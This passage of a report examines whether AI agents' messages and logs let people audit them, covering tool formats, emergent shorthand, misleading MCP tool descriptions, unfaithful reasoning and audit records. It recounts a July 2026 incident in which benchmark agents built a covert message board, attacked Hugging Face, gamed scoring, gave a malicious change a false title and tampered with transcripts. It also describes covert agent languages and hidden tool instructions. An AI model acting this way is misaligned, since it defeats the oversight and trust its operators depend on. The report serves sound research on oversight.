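### Loading descriptions only when needed

Anthropic's Tool Search Tool lets the model start with a single search function, which takes about 500 tokens. To work with GitHub, for example, the model searches for "github" and receives only the matching tool descriptions. In Anthropic's example, this cuts the tokens in the context before any work begins from about 77,000 to 8,700. The company calls this an 85% reduction, although its two figures give 89%. In its internal tests with large sets of tools, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 49% to 74%.

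*Smart Tool Selection* (Tzolov, 2025) reports smaller savings of 34% to 64% from the same technique in Spring AI, a Java framework. Results should vary because the saving depends on how many unused descriptions an agent would otherwise load.

This approach keeps the full descriptions on the servers in ordinary language, so an auditor can still fetch and read them, but the model no longer receives them all. To find out why an agent didn't use the refund tool, an auditor would need a record of the search to check whether the model received that tool's description.

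The search also works better with clear writing because it matches words in tool names and descriptions. Anthropic recommends naming a tool `search_customer_orders` and describing what it can search by and what it returns, rather than naming it `query_db_orders` with the description "Execute order query". The shorter text uses fewer tokens but makes the tool harder to find.

### Letting the model write code that calls the tools

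The model can also write a short program that calls the tools, so that the data moves between them without entering the context window. For the meeting transcript, it might write this:

```python
transcript = drive.get_document("meeting-0412")
crm.update_record("lead-208", notes=transcript["text"])
print("Transcript attached")
```

The model then receives only the words "Transcript attached". It can find the functions it needs in a folder with one file per tool.

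Anthropic says in its November 2025 post that this approach cuts token use by 98.7%, from 150,000 to 2,000. The post doesn't say which model, tools or tasks produced these figures, so they are better treated as an illustration than as a test result. Later that month, Anthropic reported that its own version of the technique cut average use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297 tokens.

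In an example from the second post, a manager asks which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary tool calls, the model receives more than 2,000 expense items and adds them up itself. With code, a program adds them up and returns only the two or three names to the model. A person who can read Python can check exactly how the program compared each total with the limit, which is harder when the model does the comparison itself. But someone who reads only the model's conversation will see the code and the names, not the expenses.

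Those expenses do pass through the tool calls. In Anthropic's version, each call the program makes is still a structured request, with a `caller` field that links it to the code. A company that logs these requests and their results can therefore reconstruct the calculation.

The same technique can hide data from the model on purpose. Anthropic describes a client that replaces customers' email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before the model sees them, then restores the real values when it passes the data to another tool. A log of the model's context would contain only the placeholders. This protects the customers, and the company can still look up the originals.

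To use code execution, the company needs a secure environment that limits what the program can do, and has to monitor it. For a single quick lookup, an ordinary tool call is simpler.

### Using command-line tools instead of MCP

Some developers avoid MCP for this kind of work. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, a comment on Anthropic's post of the same name, says he no longer uses MCP with coding agents because he finds command-line programs and code libraries more effective. To see recent changes to a project, for example, an agent can run this:

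```text
git log --since=yesterday
```

The model's training data probably includes many such commands, so the model doesn't need a description first. For an unfamiliar program, it can request the help page. Commands can be terse, but they aren't private, because public manuals explain them.

The main loss is that an MCP gateway can't log the agent's commands, because no MCP message is involved. The company has to record the commands and their output on the machine where the agent runs instead.

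The two approaches can overlap. In March 2026, Google published a command-line tool called `gws` for Gmail, Drive and its other office services. According to Techzine's *Google CLI simplifies Workspace for AI agents*, the tool returns structured JSON and can also run as an MCP server. Google offers it as an example for developers and does not promise long-term support.

### Compact data formats

JSON repeats the name of every field in every record. Here are three products as JSON, without unnecessary spaces, and then as comma-separated values:

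```text
[{"sku":"LED-9W","quantity":400,"price":2.35},{"sku":"LED-12W","quantity":150,"price":3.1},{"sku":"LED-5W","quantity":80,"price":1.9}]

sku,quantity,price
LED-9W,400,2.35
LED-12W,150,3.1
LED-5W,80,1.9
```

The first version has 134 characters and the second has 64. The difference grows with longer lists because the second version includes the field names only once. An MCP server can already return such a table as text, and most people would find it easier to read than the JSON.

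Readability suffers if the developers also drop the first line because both agents already know the order of the columns. That saves 19 more characters, but a person who sees `LED-5W,80,1.9` has to guess whether 80 is a quantity, a discount or a price in cents. In a list of 1,000 products, dropping the line still saves only 19 characters. The biggest saving comes from removing repetition, which people don't need, and the labels they do need take up little space.

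### Protocols that agents negotiate between themselves

Developers made all of these choices, but agents can also choose a format themselves. Marro and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, built a system called Agora for this purpose. In one demonstration, an agent for a London tour company asks a weather agent for the forecast in a full English sentence. After several such requests, the two agents negotiate a protocol, and the next request looks like this:

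```json
{"location": "London, UK", "date": "2024-09-27"}
```

The agents write the rules in a plain-text protocol document. The rules include that temperatures are in degrees Celsius, rainfall is in millimetres, and the weather must be described as "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" or "snowy". Each later message contains a hash of the document (a short code computed from its contents) and at least one address where the receiver can download it. Both agents also write ordinary programs to handle future requests, so they can exchange forecasts without calling a language model. If a program fails, the agents go back to English.

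Negotiating the protocol and writing the programs cost $0.043, while each exchange in English cost $0.020, so the protocol saved money by the third request. A larger test with 100 agents and 1,000 requests cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with English alone.

Most of the saving comes from calling the model less often, so the agents have little reason to make the messages cryptic. Here they replaced a sentence with labelled data and stated the units, which makes the message more precise and no harder to understand. However, an auditor needs the protocol document. No person has to approve what the agents choose, and if they had agreed to call the fields `a` and `b`, the message would be unreadable without that document.

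A saved document matters even more when agents negotiate again for every task. *Liquid Interfaces* (Correa de Sá, Lopes Filho and Schmiedel, 2026) proposes interfaces that agents create for one task and discard when it ends. The messages are still JSON, but their agreed meaning lasts only as long as the task. A company that didn't save the negotiation would have trouble interpreting the messages a month later. The proposal is conceptual and has no experimental results.

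### When agents abandon English

Researchers have studied invented languages in AI systems for decades. In a typical experiment, one agent sees an object and sends a signal, and another has to pick the object from several. From about 2016, researchers trained pairs of neural networks from scratch on such games, and the networks developed codes that worked for the task but that people couldn't read. In some experiments, the agents settled on unnecessarily long messages. These networks had no language to begin with, so the results are weak evidence about whether a model trained on English will stop using it.

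*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested that directly. One agent could see a fictional alien's symptoms, and another had the instructions for treating it. The treatments changed every round, so the agents couldn't memorise them. Each character the agents sent used one second of the time available to save the patient.

The researchers gave the agents either 2,000 characters per round or only 150, which is about 25 English words. In some runs, the agents could also discuss their performance between rounds, with no length limit. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 each played ten runs of 15 rounds under each of the four combinations of character limit and discussion.

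With the large budget, the agents kept using English. With the small budget and the discussions, they developed a shorthand with its own grammar and could use it correctly for combinations they hadn't encountered before. The researchers measured how poorly GPT-2, an older language model, predicted the messages. The average score rose from 320, with the large budget and no discussions, to 1,700. A high score shows that the messages don't resemble ordinary English, but people might still be able to work them out, since a list of product codes would also score highly.

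The discussions were essential, and they would also be very useful to an auditor because the agents agreed on their conventions there. When the researchers replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen only earlier messages and actions, the newcomer could learn the language. Weaker models that never invented a language could learn an existing one in this way. Investigators with a complete log might therefore be able to use a model as a translator.

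The pressure in the experiment also differed from that of a real token bill. The limit was in characters, and the agents knew the patient depended on it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues first tried charging by the token, but found models were poor at estimating how many tokens they used. Shorthand may not save many tokens anyway, because a common English word is often a single token while an invented abbreviation may need several. A deployed agent usually doesn't see its bill. The pressure would be stronger if developers trained agents together and rewarded them for short messages.

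*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports similar behaviour in models that process images as well as text. The models developed more efficient variants of language when the researchers explicitly told them to. Some also developed covert variants that outside observers found hard to interpret.

### The Australian report's prediction

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues argue in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that agents outside the laboratory could gradually drift from natural language toward formats that people can't interpret without special tools. They call this "legibility collapse". The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared the report for the Australian government, which published it in August 2026.

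Even with no wish to avoid supervision, agents might shorten their messages to work faster, or repeat a convention because it happened to succeed. Other agents might then copy the convention. On the open internet, no organisation is responsible for keeping messages readable. Reid and colleagues warn that the loss of readability could go unnoticed until a company needed its logs for an audit or investigation. By then, the new conventions might be hard to remove because agents depended on them.

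In their discussion of the drift toward compact or private formats, Reid and colleagues give no example of deployed agents that have made this change. They cite one source, a 2025 paper on unsolved problems in the security of multi-agent systems. They present their whole chapter on open environments as an account of what could happen, not a forecast.

The examples from real systems are less clear-cut. In AI Village, a project in which several advanced agents have shared an online environment for more than a year, the agents created a public GitHub repository so that outside agents could contact them. They revised its conventions when other agents had trouble using them. These agents developed their own way of communicating, but they published it because outside agents had to be able to use it.

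The report also mentions that Anthropic's Fable 5 tended to produce unreadable reasoning after the company optimised it for performance. This is evidence that optimisation can make a released model's text harder to follow. But the text was the model's own reasoning, which, unlike a message to another company's agent, no other agent had to understand.

As a safeguard, Reid and colleagues suggest requiring agents to attach a readable explanation to any message in a compact format:

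```json
{"message": "q7 vex 11-4", "explanation": "Order 400 dimmable bulbs by 30 October"}
```

They acknowledge that the explanation might not match the agent's actual reasoning. It might not match the compact message either, and a reviewer who doesn't know the code couldn't tell.

### Is natural language a poor medium for agents?

Some researchers would welcome a move away from natural language. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that words lose too much of what a model represents internally. They describe an agent's message in these terms:

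```text
Sender's internal state:     h
Message in words:            l = f(h)
Receiver's reconstruction:   ĥ ≈ f⁻¹(l)
Loss:                        ‖h − ĥ‖
```

The function *f* turns an internal state into words. Many different states can produce the same sentence, so the receiver can't recover the sender's exact state. If the receiver then writes to a third agent, more is lost, and the errors add up until the agents pursue different goals. Zhou and colleagues conclude that developers should consider training a new kind of model that can coordinate with others from the start.

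The mathematics shows that information is lost, but not that the loss matters. StoreBuyer doesn't need to reproduce everything inside BrightSupply's model to learn that 400 bulbs cost €1,100. The audit of LatentMAS described earlier also found no clear benefit from the sender's actual internal states on several standard tests.

Errors don't have to accumulate either, because an agent that isn't sure what a message means can ask, as BrightSupply did about the dimmable bulbs. Zhou and colleagues cite real failures, such as agents that report finishing a task they never carried out, but an agent could make that false claim in any format. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't compare a system that uses language with one that doesn't.

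Their point about ambiguity is stronger, because two agents can use the same word differently without either noticing. But agents can deal with this without giving up words.

### Certified vocabularies

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing which words two agents use in the same way. Suppose one agent sets a website's rules and another enforces them. Both receive the same posts and say whether a term such as "harmful" applies, doesn't apply, or is unclear. Their answers go into a public record. If they disagree rarely enough, the word is certified, and the agents use only certified words for important decisions.

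A small sample could make two agents look more alike than they are, so the test uses a cautious estimate of their true rate of disagreement:

```text
u = [p + z²/2k + z·√(p(1−p)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)
```

Here *k* is the number of posts on which both agents gave a definite answer, *p* is the share on which they disagreed, and *z* is 1.645 for 95% confidence. If the limit is 6%, a word with two disagreements in 100 posts passes, with an estimate of 5.9%, while a word with three fails, with 7.3%. Even if the agents never disagree, they need at least 43 posts to certify a word.

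Schoenegger and colleagues tried this on two versions of a small Qwen model trained to judge posts differently. Only two of the six terms, "benign" and "sensitive", passed certification. Disagreement fell from 5.3% with all six terms to 2.6% with only those two.

That reduction is less impressive than it sounds, because the final test used only 50 posts. With two terms, there were at most 100 comparisons, so 2.6% probably means no more than two or three disagreements. The agents also lost the words "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", which a moderator can hardly do without. In simulations with larger differences between the agents, disagreement fell by up to 96%, but in 95 of 100 such runs no word passed.

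The paper suggests repeating the test regularly, because an update can change how an agent uses a word. In one simulation, disagreement on certified words rose from 2.2% to 4.6% after such a change, then returned to about 2% once a new test removed the affected word. Agents could then try to agree on the word's meaning and certify it again. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the method. Two agents might agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk", and a dishonest agent could give false answers during the test.

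Still, the experiment shows that agents can reduce ambiguity in ordinary English words, without a private code. Agora's protocol document does something similar by stating units in plain text.

However, certification doesn't guarantee that people will understand the words. The test compares the agents only with each other, so "sensitive" would pass even if both applied it to posts that no person would describe that way. Even "q7 vex" could pass if they used it consistently. A person could still work out a rough meaning from the public record, which would show the posts each agent applied the term to. A company could also have a human moderator judge the same posts, and certify a word only if the moderator agreed with both agents.

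## Does reading the messages show people what the agents are doing?

Reading the messages shows people only part of what the agents are doing. A person can understand every word of a message and still be wrong about what the agent did or why. The best evidence comes from July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages on a shared board and many of them attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers reconstructed much of what happened. They needed the agents' written reasoning as well as their messages, and other AI agents did most of the reading.

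### Descriptions that don't match the code

Suppose a log shows that TripPlanner called a tool described as "Get the current weather in a city". The log doesn't show what the tool's code did with the city's name. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a similar tool that returns the weather but also saves the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may only want to offer better recommendations, but neither the user nor the model could learn about these extra actions from the description.

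Shi and colleagues call a tool inconsistent if it meets either of these conditions:

```text
claimed function ≠ actual function
or
the code has an effect that the description doesn't disclose
```

Researchers collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers and had a language model compare each tool's description with its code. Models tend to go along with how a question is worded, so the researchers asked once whether the two matched and once whether they differed. If the answers conflicted, a further step weighed the reasons for each. This method flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93%, as having descriptions that didn't match their code. The paper's counts imply that about 775 servers, or 35%, had at least one such tool. But 183 servers with three or more accounted for 60% of the cases.

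These are some of the real examples:

| What the description promised | What the code did |
|---|---|
| Local weather forecasts | Looked up exchange rates |
| Conversion of a PDF on the user's computer | Uploaded the PDF to an outside service |
| An order to a financial exchange, after the user confirms it | Submitted the order without asking |
| Saving generated code to a file | Also changed the file's permissions |
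| Repeating a message | Also returned a secret key |

The most common defect, in 35.4% of cases, was a description that overstated what the code could do. An agent that relies on such a tool will often fail at its task, and someone will probably notice. Undisclosed side effects, which made up 24.8% of cases, are harder to spot. A log of the PDF tool would show the file's location and the converted text, but not that the document had left the computer.

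The 9.93% figure depends on a model's judgment, and it comes from code, some of which may be for servers that nobody can run. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) tested 400 servers drawn at random from a registry of 24,135. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange with a client, and 37.5% never started. The rate of misleading descriptions among tools that people use could therefore be higher or lower than 9.93%.

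Afsar also found that 58.8% of the tools on the randomly sampled servers lacked the optional safety annotations, which state things like whether a tool changes data. A reviewer of those tools would not even have a claim from the developer to check.

### Instructions aimed at the model, and changes after approval

A tool's description can contain instructions for the model as well as an explanation of what the tool is for. These instructions are often harmless. For example, an email tool's description might include an instruction to call a second tool afterwards to clear the message from the inbox. But if another server offers a tool with the same name as that second tool, the model may call the wrong one. A dishonest developer could also write instructions that steer an agent toward something the user never requested.

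*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports an automated search for suspicious tool text in four MCP registries. The search flagged 18 servers (6, 2, 9 and 1 per registry), though some may be counted twice because registries overlap. For comparison, the researchers extracted about 31,000 tools from the four registries. Five of the flagged servers appeared to have made the innocent mistake in the email example. Suspicious tool text therefore seems to have been rare in 2025, though an automated search could miss carefully worded instructions.

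A server can also change a tool after the user has approved it. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study of MCP servers on the public internet, points out that the research defining this type of attack included no large-scale data.

Several defences are possible, but each leaves a gap:

| Defence | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
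| Save the approved description and ask the user again if it changes | New wording | New code behind the same wording |
| Install a fixed version of a server on the user's own computer | Changes to the wording or the code | Changes to any remote service the server calls |
| Check the publisher's signature, as with signed Agent Cards | Changes made by anyone else | A false description that the publisher signed |
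| Show the user the full text that the model receives | Instructions aimed at the model | Differences between the text and the code |

The last defence also requires the user to read the text. An agent with 58 tools could show its user dozens of pages before it does any work, and many people would approve them without reading them.

Shi and colleagues recommend other controls that don't depend on tools being described honestly. An application can run uncertain tools in an isolated environment, block their outgoing connections, and ask for confirmation before any tool changes data. Blocking outgoing connections would have stopped the PDF upload regardless of the tool's description. Registries could also require evidence that a tool's description matches its code, and label tools that pass a check.

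### A clear message may not give the real reason

Even if all the tools work as described, an agent's explanation for using them may be wrong. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers have tested how well this text reflects what determines the answer.

In a typical test, researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint that points to a particular option. If the model chooses that option only with the hint, the hint probably influenced the choice. The researchers then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models disclosed their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time.

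In other tests, researchers cut the model's reasoning short or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't depend on that text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors and links the results to task difficulty. A model that can answer an easy question at once has little need for written reasoning, while an error in a long calculation is more likely to carry through to the answer.

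Models that reason at length before answering are more faithful than other models, but still far from perfect. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as the model. It also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how useful the text is to a supervisor. A model's reasoning might be accurate but leave out a factor that the supervisor needed to know.

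People who read only the traffic between agents usually see even less. An A2A log, for example, contains BrightSupply's final message to StoreBuyer but not the reasoning behind it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines differences between the reasoning and the final answers of models whose weights are public. If the reasoning mentions something that the answer omits, a log of the answers alone won't reveal it. Ordinary-looking text can also carry signals that another model detects but a person does not.

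### How agents built a message board out of folder names

The Hugging Face incident began during a test in which agents were not supposed to be able to contact each other. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into target programs. It had launched tens of thousands of agents in separate environments, but they all installed software through the same internal package store. One agent discovered that it could create folders there whose names the others could see.

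That agent had concluded that its task was impossible. It posted a request for help as the name of a folder:

```text
zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA
```

The letters `zz` put the message near the top of a list sorted in reverse alphabetical order. The next words identify the target and the bug. `NO_CONSUMER` means the program discards the output of the faulty code, so the agent couldn't use the bug to get in. Most of the message is English, but a person would need to know the task to understand it.

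Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They sent the messages through a store for software packages rather than an agent protocol, so a gateway that logged only MCP and A2A traffic would have missed them, even if those protocols strictly required readable text.

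Agents had already left each other messages in the package store in June, before the board appeared. According to METR, OpenAI began a security investigation on 5 July after heavy agent activity caused an outage. The company switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the old messages, and approved new tests on 7 July. Agents were communicating through it again by the next day. Readable messages are of little use for supervising agents if nobody is watching the place where agents leave them.

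### What the investigators learned

METR, which evaluates AI systems, ran its investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning.

The investigators could see from the messages how the agents divided up work. One agent sent roughly 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Others shared code, warned each other about failed experiments and set up personal mailboxes. The agents also adopted words such as `HOLD` and `VETO` to stop others from interfering with a shared resource.

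The transcripts showed the agents' motives more clearly. The investigators had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in how OpenAI would score their work, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The categories overlap, and the investigators didn't have time to check them closely. They concluded that most agents wanted to fool the scoring system rather than steal answers.

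Many agents also knew that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it did.

In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under the title "Draft: CI diagnostics". The title was easy to understand but false, and someone who read only the title would have thought the change was routine maintenance. The investigators could compare the title with the rest of the transcript.

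### How long it took, and what went wrong

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and their report appeared on 26 August. They needed about $400,000 of computing credits to work at that pace, because people could not have read the material in the time available.

The board contained about 63,000 messages, not counting files. At ten seconds each, one person would need 175 hours to read them, or more than four working weeks. The transcripts were far longer. Many ran to several million tokens, but suppose each had only one million, or about 750,000 words:

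```text
750,000 words / 250 words per minute = 50 hours per transcript
50 hours × 1,300 transcripts         = 65,000 hours
```

That is more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore relied on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents missed data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One of them described the malicious "diagnostics" change without making clear that the agent had been deceptive.

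GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The investigators found no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they couldn't rule out that it had.

People misread the messages too. The investigators first thought that `PHASEONE` meant a stage of a joint project. Only on their third visit did they learn that it was part of an agent's name, and that some agents had tampered with the results in their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false results. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, says that all the false results they found were easy-to-notice tests. More careful tampering might have escaped them.

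The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would check, for example, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. They can't learn that from the agents' messages alone, because the agents may not know how their training affected them.

### Why imperfect messages still help

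Despite these problems, the messages were useful because they were text, which the investigators could sort with simple searches. Patterns such as `ASK` and `ANSWER` helped them classify about 93% of the board's 1.2 million entries, most of which were pieces of files. A search like this takes little compute and always gives the same result, so it provides a check on the less reliable AI analysis.

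The investigators could also trace messages to their senders. In a random sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them and identified a likely author for another six. They could then compare what an agent told the others with what it was thinking and doing at the time. Even a false message, such as the "diagnostics" title, is useful evidence in that comparison.

The files give some idea of what investigators lose when content is harder to read. Agents had split 5,855 files into more than a million encoded pieces. The investigators decoded 4,489 files but ran or inspected far fewer. If the agents had exchanged KV caches, the investigators could not have searched the content for words and would have had to study its effects on the receiving agents.

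Written reasoning can also be useful when it is incomplete. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2025 post in which METR argued that reasoning may be highly informative even when it is unfaithful. The Hugging Face transcripts support this view, since many agents openly described plans that broke their instructions, though future agents may be more guarded. In a post preserved in The Code/X Archive, an investigator says the team gained a good overall understanding of the agents' reasoning on several important topics, but expects such work to become harder.

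### What an audit record needs besides text

Better records would have answered some of the investigators' questions directly. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five questions that a record should let an auditor answer. The online shop from earlier, where a manager must approve any refund above $200, shows why each one matters:

| Question | What the shop needs to know | Problem in the Hugging Face investigation |
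|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The refund request and the payment that followed | Some transcripts contained false results |
| In what context? | Whether software blocked an earlier attempt | Transcripts had no times for individual actions, and some activity was missing |
| Did it follow the rules? | Whether a manager approved the refund first | Agents treated requests from other agents as authority to act |
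| Who was responsible? | Who asked for the refund, and which agents handled it | Any agent could post under any name |
| Is the record trustworthy? | Whether anyone could have changed it | Agents looked for ways to alter their transcripts |

People can answer only some of these questions from an ordinary MCP log. It might show a clear request to refund $250, but the protocol doesn't require the request to include the manager's approval. Nian and colleagues say that a check of such a rule can have three results: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or there isn't enough in the record to tell. If no entry has a field for approvals, there will never be enough to tell, even if the shop logs every message.

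A fuller record of the refund might look like this:

```json
{
  "step": 14,
  "previous_step": 13,
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:31:07Z",
  "agent": "support-3",
  "requested_by": "customer-5512",
  "approval": {"manager": "manager-7", "time": "2026-10-05T09:30:41Z"},
  "call": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {"order_id": "A-2040", "amount": 250, "unit": "dollars"}
  },
  "effect": {"payment_id": "pay-8810", "amount_usd": 250},
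  "previous_entry_hash": "9c1f07e2"
}
```

Software around the agent has to add everything outside the `call` field. The `approval` field shows that a manager agreed 26 seconds before the call, so an auditor can decide whether the agent followed the rule. The `effect` field should come from the payment service, because the tool's own reply might be wrong. The shop would need a separate record of outgoing connections to find out whether the tool also sent the customer's details to another company.

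The order of events matters as well. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, changes the text and then gets a person's approval. A log that contains only the final email doesn't show whether the agent followed the normal process or worked around a rule. If the log shows no approval, the approval may not have happened or the software may have failed to record it. Marking the start and end of each stage would help an auditor tell the difference.

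METR's investigators had to reconstruct the order themselves. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example after running a command that displays the date, and estimated the times of the actions in between. OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions so that the investigators could test the method.

The agents on the board also had trouble telling who had sent a message. On 13 July, one of them accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. Agents then began to sign messages with cryptographic keys, and at least 19 of them published a key. But one agent seemed to act on a signed message without checking the signature. A signature proved only that the same key had signed several messages, not that a person had given the sender any authority.

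Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records in four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At the second, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At the third, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before. At the highest, a digital signature lets an outsider verify the record without trusting the company's own system. No level protects against information that was false when the software recorded it, which is another reason to collect evidence of an action's effects from an independent source.

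The extra work need not slow agents much. Checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds in the paper's tests. That doesn't include the resources needed to store the records or protect the personal information in them. In tests without the usual logs, Nian and colleagues could still recover part of the information about who was responsible.

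## Do customers, platforms and laws ask for traffic that can be inspected?

Customers, platforms and laws increasingly require agents' actions to be recorded and checked, but mostly in ways that software can handle. In November 2026, Google made such checks a condition of access to Workspace, its office suite. From 1 February 2027, AI agents must reach Workspace data through Google's MCP servers or its command-line tool.

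### Google's rule for Workspace

Google announced the rule on 24 November in a post called *Built for trust and control*, according to Mynavi News, a Japanese news site. The rule came with new contract terms, the Workspace AI Tools Addendum. The MCP servers cover Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Calendar, Chat and Tasks. The command-line tool is for agents that run on a user's own machine. In March, Google had offered such a tool only as an example for developers.

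Until now, an agent could use the same REST interfaces as any other program, and ordinary applications still can. According to Gerke in *Google zieht die Zügel an*, Google will limit an agent that keeps calling them directly to the quota of the free Standard tier, whatever tier its developer has. The developer would also be breaking the addendum.

REST requests to Workspace are mostly JSON and about as easy for a person to read as MCP tool calls, so the switch to MCP does little to make the traffic more readable. It does let Google tell agents apart from other software and run its checks between each agent and the data.

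### What Google checks

Suppose the hardware shop uses Workspace, and its purchasing agent, StoreBuyer, wants to email the shop's terms to BrightSupply. With an invented tool name, the call might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "sales@brightsupply.example",
    "subject": "Our terms",
    "body": "Here are our terms for the 400 bulbs.",
    "attachment": "drive-file-219"
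  }
}
```

Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* gives the fullest account of the checks. For this email, they would work roughly as follows:

1. StoreBuyer identifies itself through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without the user's password. It must use a client ID reserved for agents, and the MCP servers reject any other kind.
2. The server checks which actions the user has allowed. If StoreBuyer may only read email, the call fails.
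3. The server checks whether the user may open the attached file, and whether the file has a label such as "confidential".
4. Data loss prevention (DLP) rules, which the shop's administrator sets, look for content that must not leave the company, such as bank card numbers.
5. The user receives a request to approve the email, because it is going outside the company. Changes to who can see a Drive file and bulk edits also need approval, but drafting an email doesn't.
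6. Google records the action and the approval in an audit log. The administrator can read the log and withdraw the agent's access.

Most of these rules predate the agents. In May 2026, Google's *securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* presented classification labels and data protection rules as the basis for controlling AI features too.

Only the fifth step requires a person to understand something at the time. For a change in file sharing, Google's software could build a question such as "Share terms.pdf with sales@brightsupply.example?" from the structured fields, even if the agent had written no English. But an email's meaning is in its body, and a user couldn't judge one that read "q7 vex 11-4".

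### Quotas, charges and Google's reasons

Developers can choose between two tiers:

| | Standard | Scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for MCP requests | 5,000 for each project and service | Higher, on request |
| Price | Free | From 1 April 2027, Google charges for every successful MCP request to Gmail, Calendar and Drive |

A limit of 5,000 requests a day allows one every 17 seconds, which is plenty for one shop. But the limit applies to the developer's whole project, so if a software company serves 1,000 customers from one project, each customer gets an average of five Gmail requests a day. Playtech.ro's *Google introduce o limită pentru agenții AI care folosesc Gmail și Drive* adds that some MCP operations count as several requests because they trigger several calls. Gerke reports that, according to Google, more than 99% of active developers stay within the free quotas.

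The quota may be a weak penalty for agents that ignore the rule. In August, before Google announced the quota, its *Usage limits* page listed a limit of 1,000,000 free requests a day for projects using Calendar's REST interface, 200 times the new MCP limit. If Google keeps that threshold in the Standard tier, an agent that breaks the rule could make more free requests than one that follows it, and the addendum would matter more than the quota.

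Google's main reason for the change is that an access token no longer shows what a person wants. REST interfaces were built "for human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent", according to the announcement, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. When someone clicked a button in a calendar app, the resulting request usually matched what they wanted. But an agent with the same token can make thousands of requests that its user never thought about. Google executives Chandu Thota and Brad Calder conclude that "policy checks, data boundaries, and human confirmation have to live in the request path".

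In May, Google had also cited abuse of its interfaces and the accidental export of large amounts of data as reasons for its tiers. It claims that the new routes use fewer tokens and respond faster.

The rule also benefits Google commercially. The addendum bans developers from storing raw Workspace data permanently or training models on it. They may keep "Google Technical Information", which includes embeddings, memory indexes, user profiles and maps of an organisation's structure, for no more than 30 days. These limits protect customers, but they also make it harder for a rival to build a lasting index of a company's documents, while Google sells its own AI features for the same data.

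Other platforms may not follow Google. Microsoft limits requests to Graph, its interface for office data, but has no comparable system of charges for agents, according to a Business Insider report that Playtech.ro summarises.

### How a gateway inspects MCP and A2A traffic

Google's Workspace servers receive only requests for Workspace data. A company that wants to check its agents' other traffic can send it through a gateway, such as Google Cloud's Agent Gateway, which handles MCP, A2A and requests to language models.

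Suppose the online shop from earlier puts a gateway in front of its refund tool. A call would pass through these steps:

1. The agent opens an encrypted connection to the gateway, which decrypts the request.
2. The gateway looks up the agent in a registry and confirms its identity.
3. It checks the destination. Under a default-deny rule, it refuses any destination that the shop hasn't approved.
4. It reads the headers, which include `Mcp-Method: tools/call` and `Mcp-Name: issue_refund`, and checks whether this agent may use this tool.
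5. If the shop has set rules about arguments, the gateway parses the body and compares it with them.
6. A screening service searches the text for prompt injection, meaning text that tries to give the model new instructions, and for confidential data.
7. The gateway records its decision. If it accepts the call, it forwards the request over a second encrypted connection.

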